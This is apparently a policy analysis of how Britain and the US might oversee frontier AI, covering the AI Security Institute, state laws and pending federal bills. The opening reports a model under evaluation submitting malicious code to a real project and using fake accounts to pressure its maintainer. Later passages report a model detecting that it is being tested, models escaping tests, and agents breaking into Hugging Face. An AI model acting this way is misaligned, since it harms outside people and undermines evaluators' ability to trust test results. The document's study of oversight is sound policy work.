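The institute's expertise did not prevent an accident in its own tests. In July 2026, models under evaluation acted against real people outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no harm. The institute published an incident report and tightened its security, but no AI statute required it to do either. Any organization that runs dangerous tests, including a future regulator, will need rules for its own laboratory.

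### A request from Washington

MPs saw the weakness in this arrangement early. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's recruitment but expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Access then improved, and the concern looked exaggerated for about two years.

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason and did not link the decision to the institute's July findings about Mythos 5. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to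 keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. This request is a better explanation than retaliation for the July findings, though the timing made retaliation a natural suspicion. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He had reportedly lobbied for the change. By then a group of US organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for about a month. Narayan says he is "very confident" that Britain will be able to test the latest models, but adds that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome is (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

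Refusals may be more common than press reports suggest. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute their latest models before release. Narayan replied in writing that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often companies refuse, much as New Yorkers cannot tell which employers have ignored the duty to audit hiring software.

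A British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. Suppose a test by the institute is worth £2 million to a company, and sharing the model costs it £1 million in staff time and security risk. The company will cooperate. If sharing would also anger its home government, at a cost of £5 million, the company will refuse unless it expects a British penalty of more than £4 million. But if American law forbids what British law requires, the company cannot obey both, however large the fine. According to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but a developer might then decide not to sell there, since the British market is smaller than the EU's.

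The institute has no formal say over when a company releases a model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model on 30 November, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. If Amodei instead released the model early, the institute could only object.

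### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, can reach the prime minister quickly. On 29 November 2026 they sent Andy Burnham a four-page assessment, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also say there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

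If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, its results will look too reassuring. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was under test in 85% of runs, although the institute had tried to disguise the tests. The power to demand access to a model would not solve this problem. It would help more if the institute could demand a company's records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because those records come from outside the test.

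According to the same account, companies use their strongest models internally for months before any state body sees them. On Anthropic's internal platform, automated monitoring had flagged about 100,000 logs, of which people read about 50. A right to test models shortly before release would not address risks that arise during those months. The right would have to apply earlier, and the institute would need staff to exercise it continuously.

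Burnham responded with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript, in which the prime minister suggests that independent experts might work inside AI companies and that developers should report incidents rapidly. He wants countries to agree on a common approach when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. So far these are principles for negotiation and bind no company. The letter still shows how much influence a trusted technical body can have, since few regulators can change a prime minister's public position within a day.

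### Regulators with powers but few specialists

British policy leaves most AI risks to existing regulators, which apply the laws they already enforce in areas such as data protection, financial services and medical devices. In a parliamentary exchange in May 2026, a minister promised to keep enforcing existing law "very robustly". Unlike the institute, these regulators can investigate and punish companies, but most have far less technical expertise.

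Regulators' resources vary widely. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said in 2024 that it had about 60 AI specialists. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination by hiring software, had an annual budget of about £17 million that had not grown since 2016. The AI Security Institute's 2025 budget was nearly four times as large, although the commission must cover every kind of discrimination in Britain.

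In 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to prepare for AI. If ten regulators had shared it equally, each could have paid ten specialists £100,000 for one year. The Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient. The institute could lend experts to regulators, but those experts know most about hacking, weapons and loss of control, while a regulator that suspects a lender of discrimination needs someone who understands credit data.

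No sector regulator is responsible for advanced models as such. A developer whose model escapes from a test might break laws on computer misuse or data protection, but nobody has a general duty to check the developer's precautions beforehand. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, and whether the government was considering new statutory requirements.

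### Whether to give the institute powers

The campaign group ControlAI wants an independent AI regulator built on the institute. It points out that Kyle said Labour would work to make companies' safety commitments mandatory, but they remain voluntary. Building on the institute is practical because Britain already has the staff. A regulator built from scratch would have to recruit from the same small pool and might take years to learn what the institute already knows.

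But new powers alone would not make the institute independent, because it is part of a government department, and ministers who want AI investment could influence a decision to punish a developer. Parliament would also need stronger oversight of it. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute and got no confirmed reply until September, when the institute proposed a date on which MPs were away. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. Such delays would be more serious if the institute could impose fines.

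Other campaigners want a broader law. On 17 November human rights and technology organisations urged Burnham to introduce an AI bill with binding duties, bans on some uses and an independent oversight body that has the "capacity, power and resources" to hold people to account. They were worried about systems that deny Black people housing and welfare or help decide asylum cases. Such systems are largely outside the institute's expertise. A separate regulator could hire for that work and leave the institute free to do research. But companies would still hesitate to share damaging information with the institute if it passed that information to the regulator. Without it, the regulator would have to repeat the institute's tests.

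The case for keeping cooperation with the institute voluntary is that developers may share less if compelled. Under the voluntary arrangement, OpenAI let the institute run models without their safeguards. An engineer who explains a model's weaknesses to a fellow researcher may be more guarded with an inspector. A developer facing possible penalties might supply only what the law required, late and through its lawyers, so the institute might learn less even though it had more authority.

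This argument is stronger against giving the institute the power to fine than against giving it a right of access. Even the American nuclear industry's own safety institute needed a regulator's backing when some plants ignored its advice. Companies may also object less than the argument assumes. Burnham told the committee that people in the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed. The companies may prefer rules that also bind their competitors, since a company that cooperates alone takes on burdens that others avoid.

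Close cooperation can also create conflicts of interest. Onwurah's letter questioned the appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called it a clear conflict of interest. The case does not involve the institute's tests, but the institute draws on the same small community of experts. It also has reason to stay on good terms with companies that can end its access. A legal right to test would make it less dependent on their goodwill.

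A modest law could require the largest developers to give the institute access and report serious incidents, and leave penalties to a separate body or the courts. It would rely on staff Britain already employs, so it would need less new capacity than a general regulator. It would strengthen the institute's position when a company itself prefers not to cooperate. In a case like Mythos 5.1, where the company's own government objects, Britain would also need an agreement with the United States.

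## US frontier AI laws: designs that ask less of the state, and proposals that ask more

California already has a law similar to the modest one that Britain could pass. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to report serious incidents to the state, but it gives officials no right to test models. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which lawmakers later amended to resemble California's law. Both laws cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only a handful of companies qualify.

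### The work that California and New York give their officials

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | The developer publishes it for anyone to read | The developer publishes it for anyone to read |
| Serious incidents | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer tells a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
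| Whistleblowers | Employers may not retaliate, and employees can sue | No separate protection |
| Who can seek a fine | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Staff and money | Existing state offices do the work | The new office can charge developers for its costs |

Both laws let the developer decide which dangers to test for and which safeguards are enough, then require it to publish those decisions in a framework and follow it. The state doesn't have to write a technical standard for how safe a model must be, and anyone can check that a framework is online. But a developer can comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

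Someone still has to notice when a company departs from its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the first check at no cost to the state by comparing two public documents, but to settle the dispute, the Attorney General would need people who can judge what the model can do.

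SB 53's fine is also small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer earns an extra $30 million by skipping a test that its framework promises and releasing a model a month early. If this counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $1 million, so the company comes out $29 million ahead even if it is certain to be punished. Hiring more investigators would not change that incentive. The law has to work mainly through reputation, employees' consciences and other people's use of the published documents.

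Those people see only part of what the state receives. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. In September 2026, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that developers had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The coalition wants government standards and mandatory independent audits. It did not identify any breach of SB 53 in its letter, and a company could report every incident to California and the public would still learn very little.

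SB 53 also provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give researchers and small companies access to expensive hardware. Lawmakers made this costly part of the law conditional on a later appropriation, while the cheaper duties on developers took effect without one. CalCompute could eventually help California train independent evaluators, but developers can publish their frameworks without it.

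### Colorado's law never reached its start date

Colorado tried to regulate a much larger group with its AI Act of May 2024, which applied to developers and users of AI systems that help make important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans and housing. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most organisations using such a system also had to assess its impact, tell people about it and give anyone turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal. Only the Attorney General could enforce these duties.

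Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025 he called a special session to address a budget shortfall and the AI law's cost to businesses and to state and local government. Legislators could not agree on a revision, so they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law, as Gaikwad and colleagues note, so the original duties never applied.

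The case therefore provides no evidence about whether Colorado could have enforced its original law, but it does show how cost and readiness can become arguments for revising a law as well as delaying it. Some businesses that wanted more time also objected to the duties themselves, and each postponement gave them another chance to change the text. Hiring more inspectors would have addressed only the complaint about enforcement. Employers and lenders would still have had to pay for impact assessments, whereas the costs of SB 53 fall on a few companies that already write safety frameworks.

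States also have limited expertise in designing such laws. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had created committees to study AI, and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports tended to discuss benefits more fully than risks, which they often described only briefly. The study cites earlier research in which states with committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. This may be because committees help legislators write laws, or because legislatures that already want a law create a committee first.

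### Visible measures before enforceable remedies

North Carolina took a less demanding first step by making its own AI systems visible to officials. Gaikwad and colleagues, who studied the state, call this pattern "visibility-first governance". They distinguish an inventory, which lists the systems officials run and who is responsible for them, from a remedy, which lets an affected person learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge it and have it corrected.

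North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use instructs agencies to notify people whom a system may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to notify someone who was refused a benefit, that person cannot rely on the framework in court. The state's July 2026 roadmap assigns an owner and a date to every recommendation, and schedules the missing protections for 2026 and 2027.

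Limited capacity and divided authority help explain why the inventory came first, but nine interviews in one state are not enough to establish how much sooner remedies would have come with more money. Gaikwad and colleagues also identify a testable danger that inventories and a public roadmap may earn public trust before anyone can use a binding complaint procedure. If the roadmap's dates pass without such a procedure, lack of time will be a less convincing explanation for its absence.

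Federal policy shows that remedies are also easier to lose. When the Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, it kept the requirements for inventories and appeals but dropped agencies' duties to notify people and to let them opt out.

The state frontier laws follow a similar order. SB 53 gives officials and the public information, but it gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue, so they must rely on ordinary liability law.

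### Four substitutes for an expert agency

If a regulatory agency cannot hire enough specialists, a legislature can use disclosure, liability, insurance and private verification, each of which shifts a different part of the specialists' work to people outside the agency.

Disclosure relies on journalists, investors, researchers and competitors to read what companies publish. It works best when these readers can compare one company with another, or a company's promises with what happened. It works badly when the harmful conduct takes place entirely inside a company and the published document is the only evidence.

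Liability gives developers a reason to find dangers that no official has thought of, because they must pay for the harm. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If there is a 0.1% chance that a model causes $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion, the expected damage is $1 billion but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million. The developer would lose money on a $500 million safeguard that removes the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent twice that much in expected damage. Victims may also struggle to prove their case, since they may never learn which model did the damage.

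Disclosure and liability can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A court can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to follow that framework. Policy researcher Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats liability as insufficient during the transition to advanced AI. His draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combined transparency duties with a clearer role for the common law, the rules that judges develop through cases. It would also have imposed a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules.

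Insurance can turn a distant liability into a yearly premium. If an insurer covers $500 million of damage and a safeguard cuts the annual chance of a full payout from 2% to 1%, the insurer saves $5 million a year on average. It can offer part of that saving as a discount and pay an engineer to check the safeguard. But the insurer has no financial reason to care about damage above the policy's limit, and it has few past AI accidents on which to base a premium. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms such as fraud or data leaks better than an unprecedented catastrophe.

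### Ball's case for private governance

Private verification goes furthest in replacing the agency, because specialists outside government decide whether a company is careful enough. In Ball's proposal, a government authorises several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and checking methods. A developer may choose one to oversee it. If that body certifies that the developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer is protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) over customers' misuse of its models.

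Ball expects a given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, and notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. A central regulator writing rules for one kind of model may therefore finish after developers have moved on. Competing private bodies could try different methods, change them quickly and recruit without a civil service pay scale. Ball also wants them to oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so that a change in how engineers build models doesn't put a developer outside the rules.

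He points out that only a few companies build frontier models, so regulators can track them without a massive increase in state capacity. This is a good reason to start with the frontier, but it supports a small public regulator almost as well as a private one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

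Ball's incentive also works better for customer misuse than for loss of control. A developer worried about lawsuits after customers use its model for fraud has a clear reason to join. But the protection doesn't cover harm that a model causes without customer misuse, such as by escaping during testing. Keeping developers liable for that harm is sensible, but it gives them no extra reason to seek certification against it.

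### Who checks the verifiers

Competition between private verifiers can lower standards as well as improve methods. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million to a developer. A strict verifier requires safeguards that cost $10 million, while a lenient one requires safeguards that cost $2 million. Both certificates provide the same protection, so a developer that cares only about money chooses the lenient verifier and saves $8 million.

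The government can remove this advantage by closing lenient verifiers and withdrawing their clients' protection. The developer then has to weigh the $8 million saving against the chance of losing $50 million. The strict verifier becomes the cheaper choice once the lenient one has more than a 16% chance of losing its licence, assuming the strict one is sure to keep its own. Officials can create that risk only if they can tell the two apart before a disaster happens. Private verification can therefore reduce the number of public specialists a country needs, but those who remain must be just as skilled.

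Both the verifiers and their supervisor can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee. A verifier with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. Its staff and the officials who supervise it may also hope to work for a developer one day. The audit experiment in India suggests that someone other than the audited company should choose and pay the auditor.

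The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of three bills now before Congress, would rely on licensed verifiers and tries to control these risks. Under its July text, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Officials must revoke the licence if the verifier is no longer independent, its methods become obsolete, or models it verified prove inadequately safe. The last ground does not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems.

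But each developer would still hire its own verifier. The benchmark is also hard to apply. It treats mitigation as "acceptable" when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could estimate both very differently. The officials supervising them would have no measurement to check the estimates against, as a waste water regulator has when it takes a second sample. The bill does let officials consult expert panels on licences, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan adds that Congress's auditor would report every year on verifiers' independence. These checks need fewer staff than testing every model, but the panels would have to include people who don't depend on the industry.

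An earlier draft would have protected verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Without such immunity, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and few organisations might apply for a licence. But immunity would also prevent victims from suing a careless verifier, leaving the licensing office as almost the only check on its work.

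### From a large draft to a small office

That earlier draft was the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her support, according to LawAI (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours. The draft combined duties for frontier developers with measures on workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

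Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, calls this fast for Congress. The new bill left out more than the companion measures. The June draft had given the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years and let officials pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill gave the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it created in a single line among its definitions.

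*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July text, points out that the bill authorised no budget, granted no special hiring powers and allowed only very limited fees. Yet the new office had 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, on licensing verifiers and on which changes to a model count as substantial. If it gave the public 60 days to comment, it would have had 120 days left to find an under secretary, recruit staff, draft the rules and answer the comments. Using CAISI would have saved some time, although CAISI had recently lost Chris Fall and the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

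Even the June draft's $100 million was only an authorisation, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The July bill omitted the authorisation, although sponsors can add it later, and the critique expects them to do something to establish and fund the office.

The July bill would have required every frontier developer to report serious incidents and publish information about new models. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have needed a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself was good enough. These tiers would have limited the most difficult judgements to a very small group of developers.

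Fines under the bill could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The developer that gained $30 million by releasing a model a month early would have faced a fine of up to $30 million, not SB 53's $1 million. State attorneys general could have enforced the law alongside the federal attorney general, which would have added enforcement staff at no federal cost. But the bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. This would have removed alternatives to a thinly staffed federal office, making that office more important.

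### Three bills before Congress in December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. It is now one of three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress has not passed any of the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

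| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | The government can block a dangerous one | The developer needs approval first | Evaluators test it first, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
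| Main work for the state | License and supervise verifiers | Decide on every covered release | Write safety standards, test models and watch development |

The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it gives officials the fewest technical judgements to make. Its emergency power would still require expertise. Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days on a full finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A verifier that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but officials would need to understand the report well enough to defend it against the developer's engineers.

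Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Schiff (2026) had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that a law should require independent monitors inside AI companies, which he called one of the most promising ideas. His bill goes further by making approval a condition of release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

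When an agency is short of staff, a release rule can hold models up or let them out untested. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. The earlier estimate that 20 specialists at the EU's AI Office could cover five developers assumes that releases are spread evenly over the year. If all five developers release a model in the same month, each evaluation takes 12 person-months and the deadline is one month, the agency needs 60 specialists. With only 20, it can finish one evaluation before the deadline, and the other four models can be released untested.

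If approval is required, the shortage makes those four models wait instead of letting them through. Developers then have a reason to lobby for a better-staffed agency, just as manufacturers want enough approval bodies for their products. But they also have a reason to lobby for exemptions, and a president who wants American companies to move fast may prefer to grant them. An approval rule is therefore safer than a deadline only if officials can resist pressure to approve models they have not had time to examine.

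The SAFE AI Act would require the most state capacity. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, covering the months when outsiders know least about them. The government would set safety standards that every covered model must meet. CAISI could also require developers to maintain human oversight and to limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources they put into development. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, because officials could compare data centre records. Checking capabilities would require an agreed measure and people who can tell when a model is hiding what it can do.

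One of the bill's provisions would move work away from the agency by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim could seek damages without waiting for a regulator to investigate. The courts would still need evidence of which model acted and what it did, and the bill's incident reports might supply some of it.

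In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said that developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. The announcement proposes civil penalties and emergency powers but gives no figures for staff or funding. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. A developer that releases a model every three months would release six in that time. The agency could use the delay to hire staff and write standards, but only if Congress provides money at the start. Otherwise, the agency could end the 18 months no better prepared, as many European authorities did.

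### The White House accord

The federal government has meanwhile obtained some of the same measures without a statute. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed, under a voluntary accord with President Trump, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies pay for both, so the government needs few staff to start the arrangement.

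Internal teams know the models best and can warn of a problem before any official hears of it. But their managers can overrule them, and a team that delays a profitable release may be unpopular. Outside auditors depend less on one manager, though they still need to keep their clients. Neither group can fine the company or stop a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could lose its licence for poor work, but the accord has no equivalent provision.

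The companies may keep their promises anyway, because all six have a large stake in good relations with a government that buys AI, controls exports and can influence when a model comes out. That pressure works quickly and requires few resources, but it depends on what the current administration wants, and breaking the accord is not illegal. The timetable is also awkward, because developers must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.
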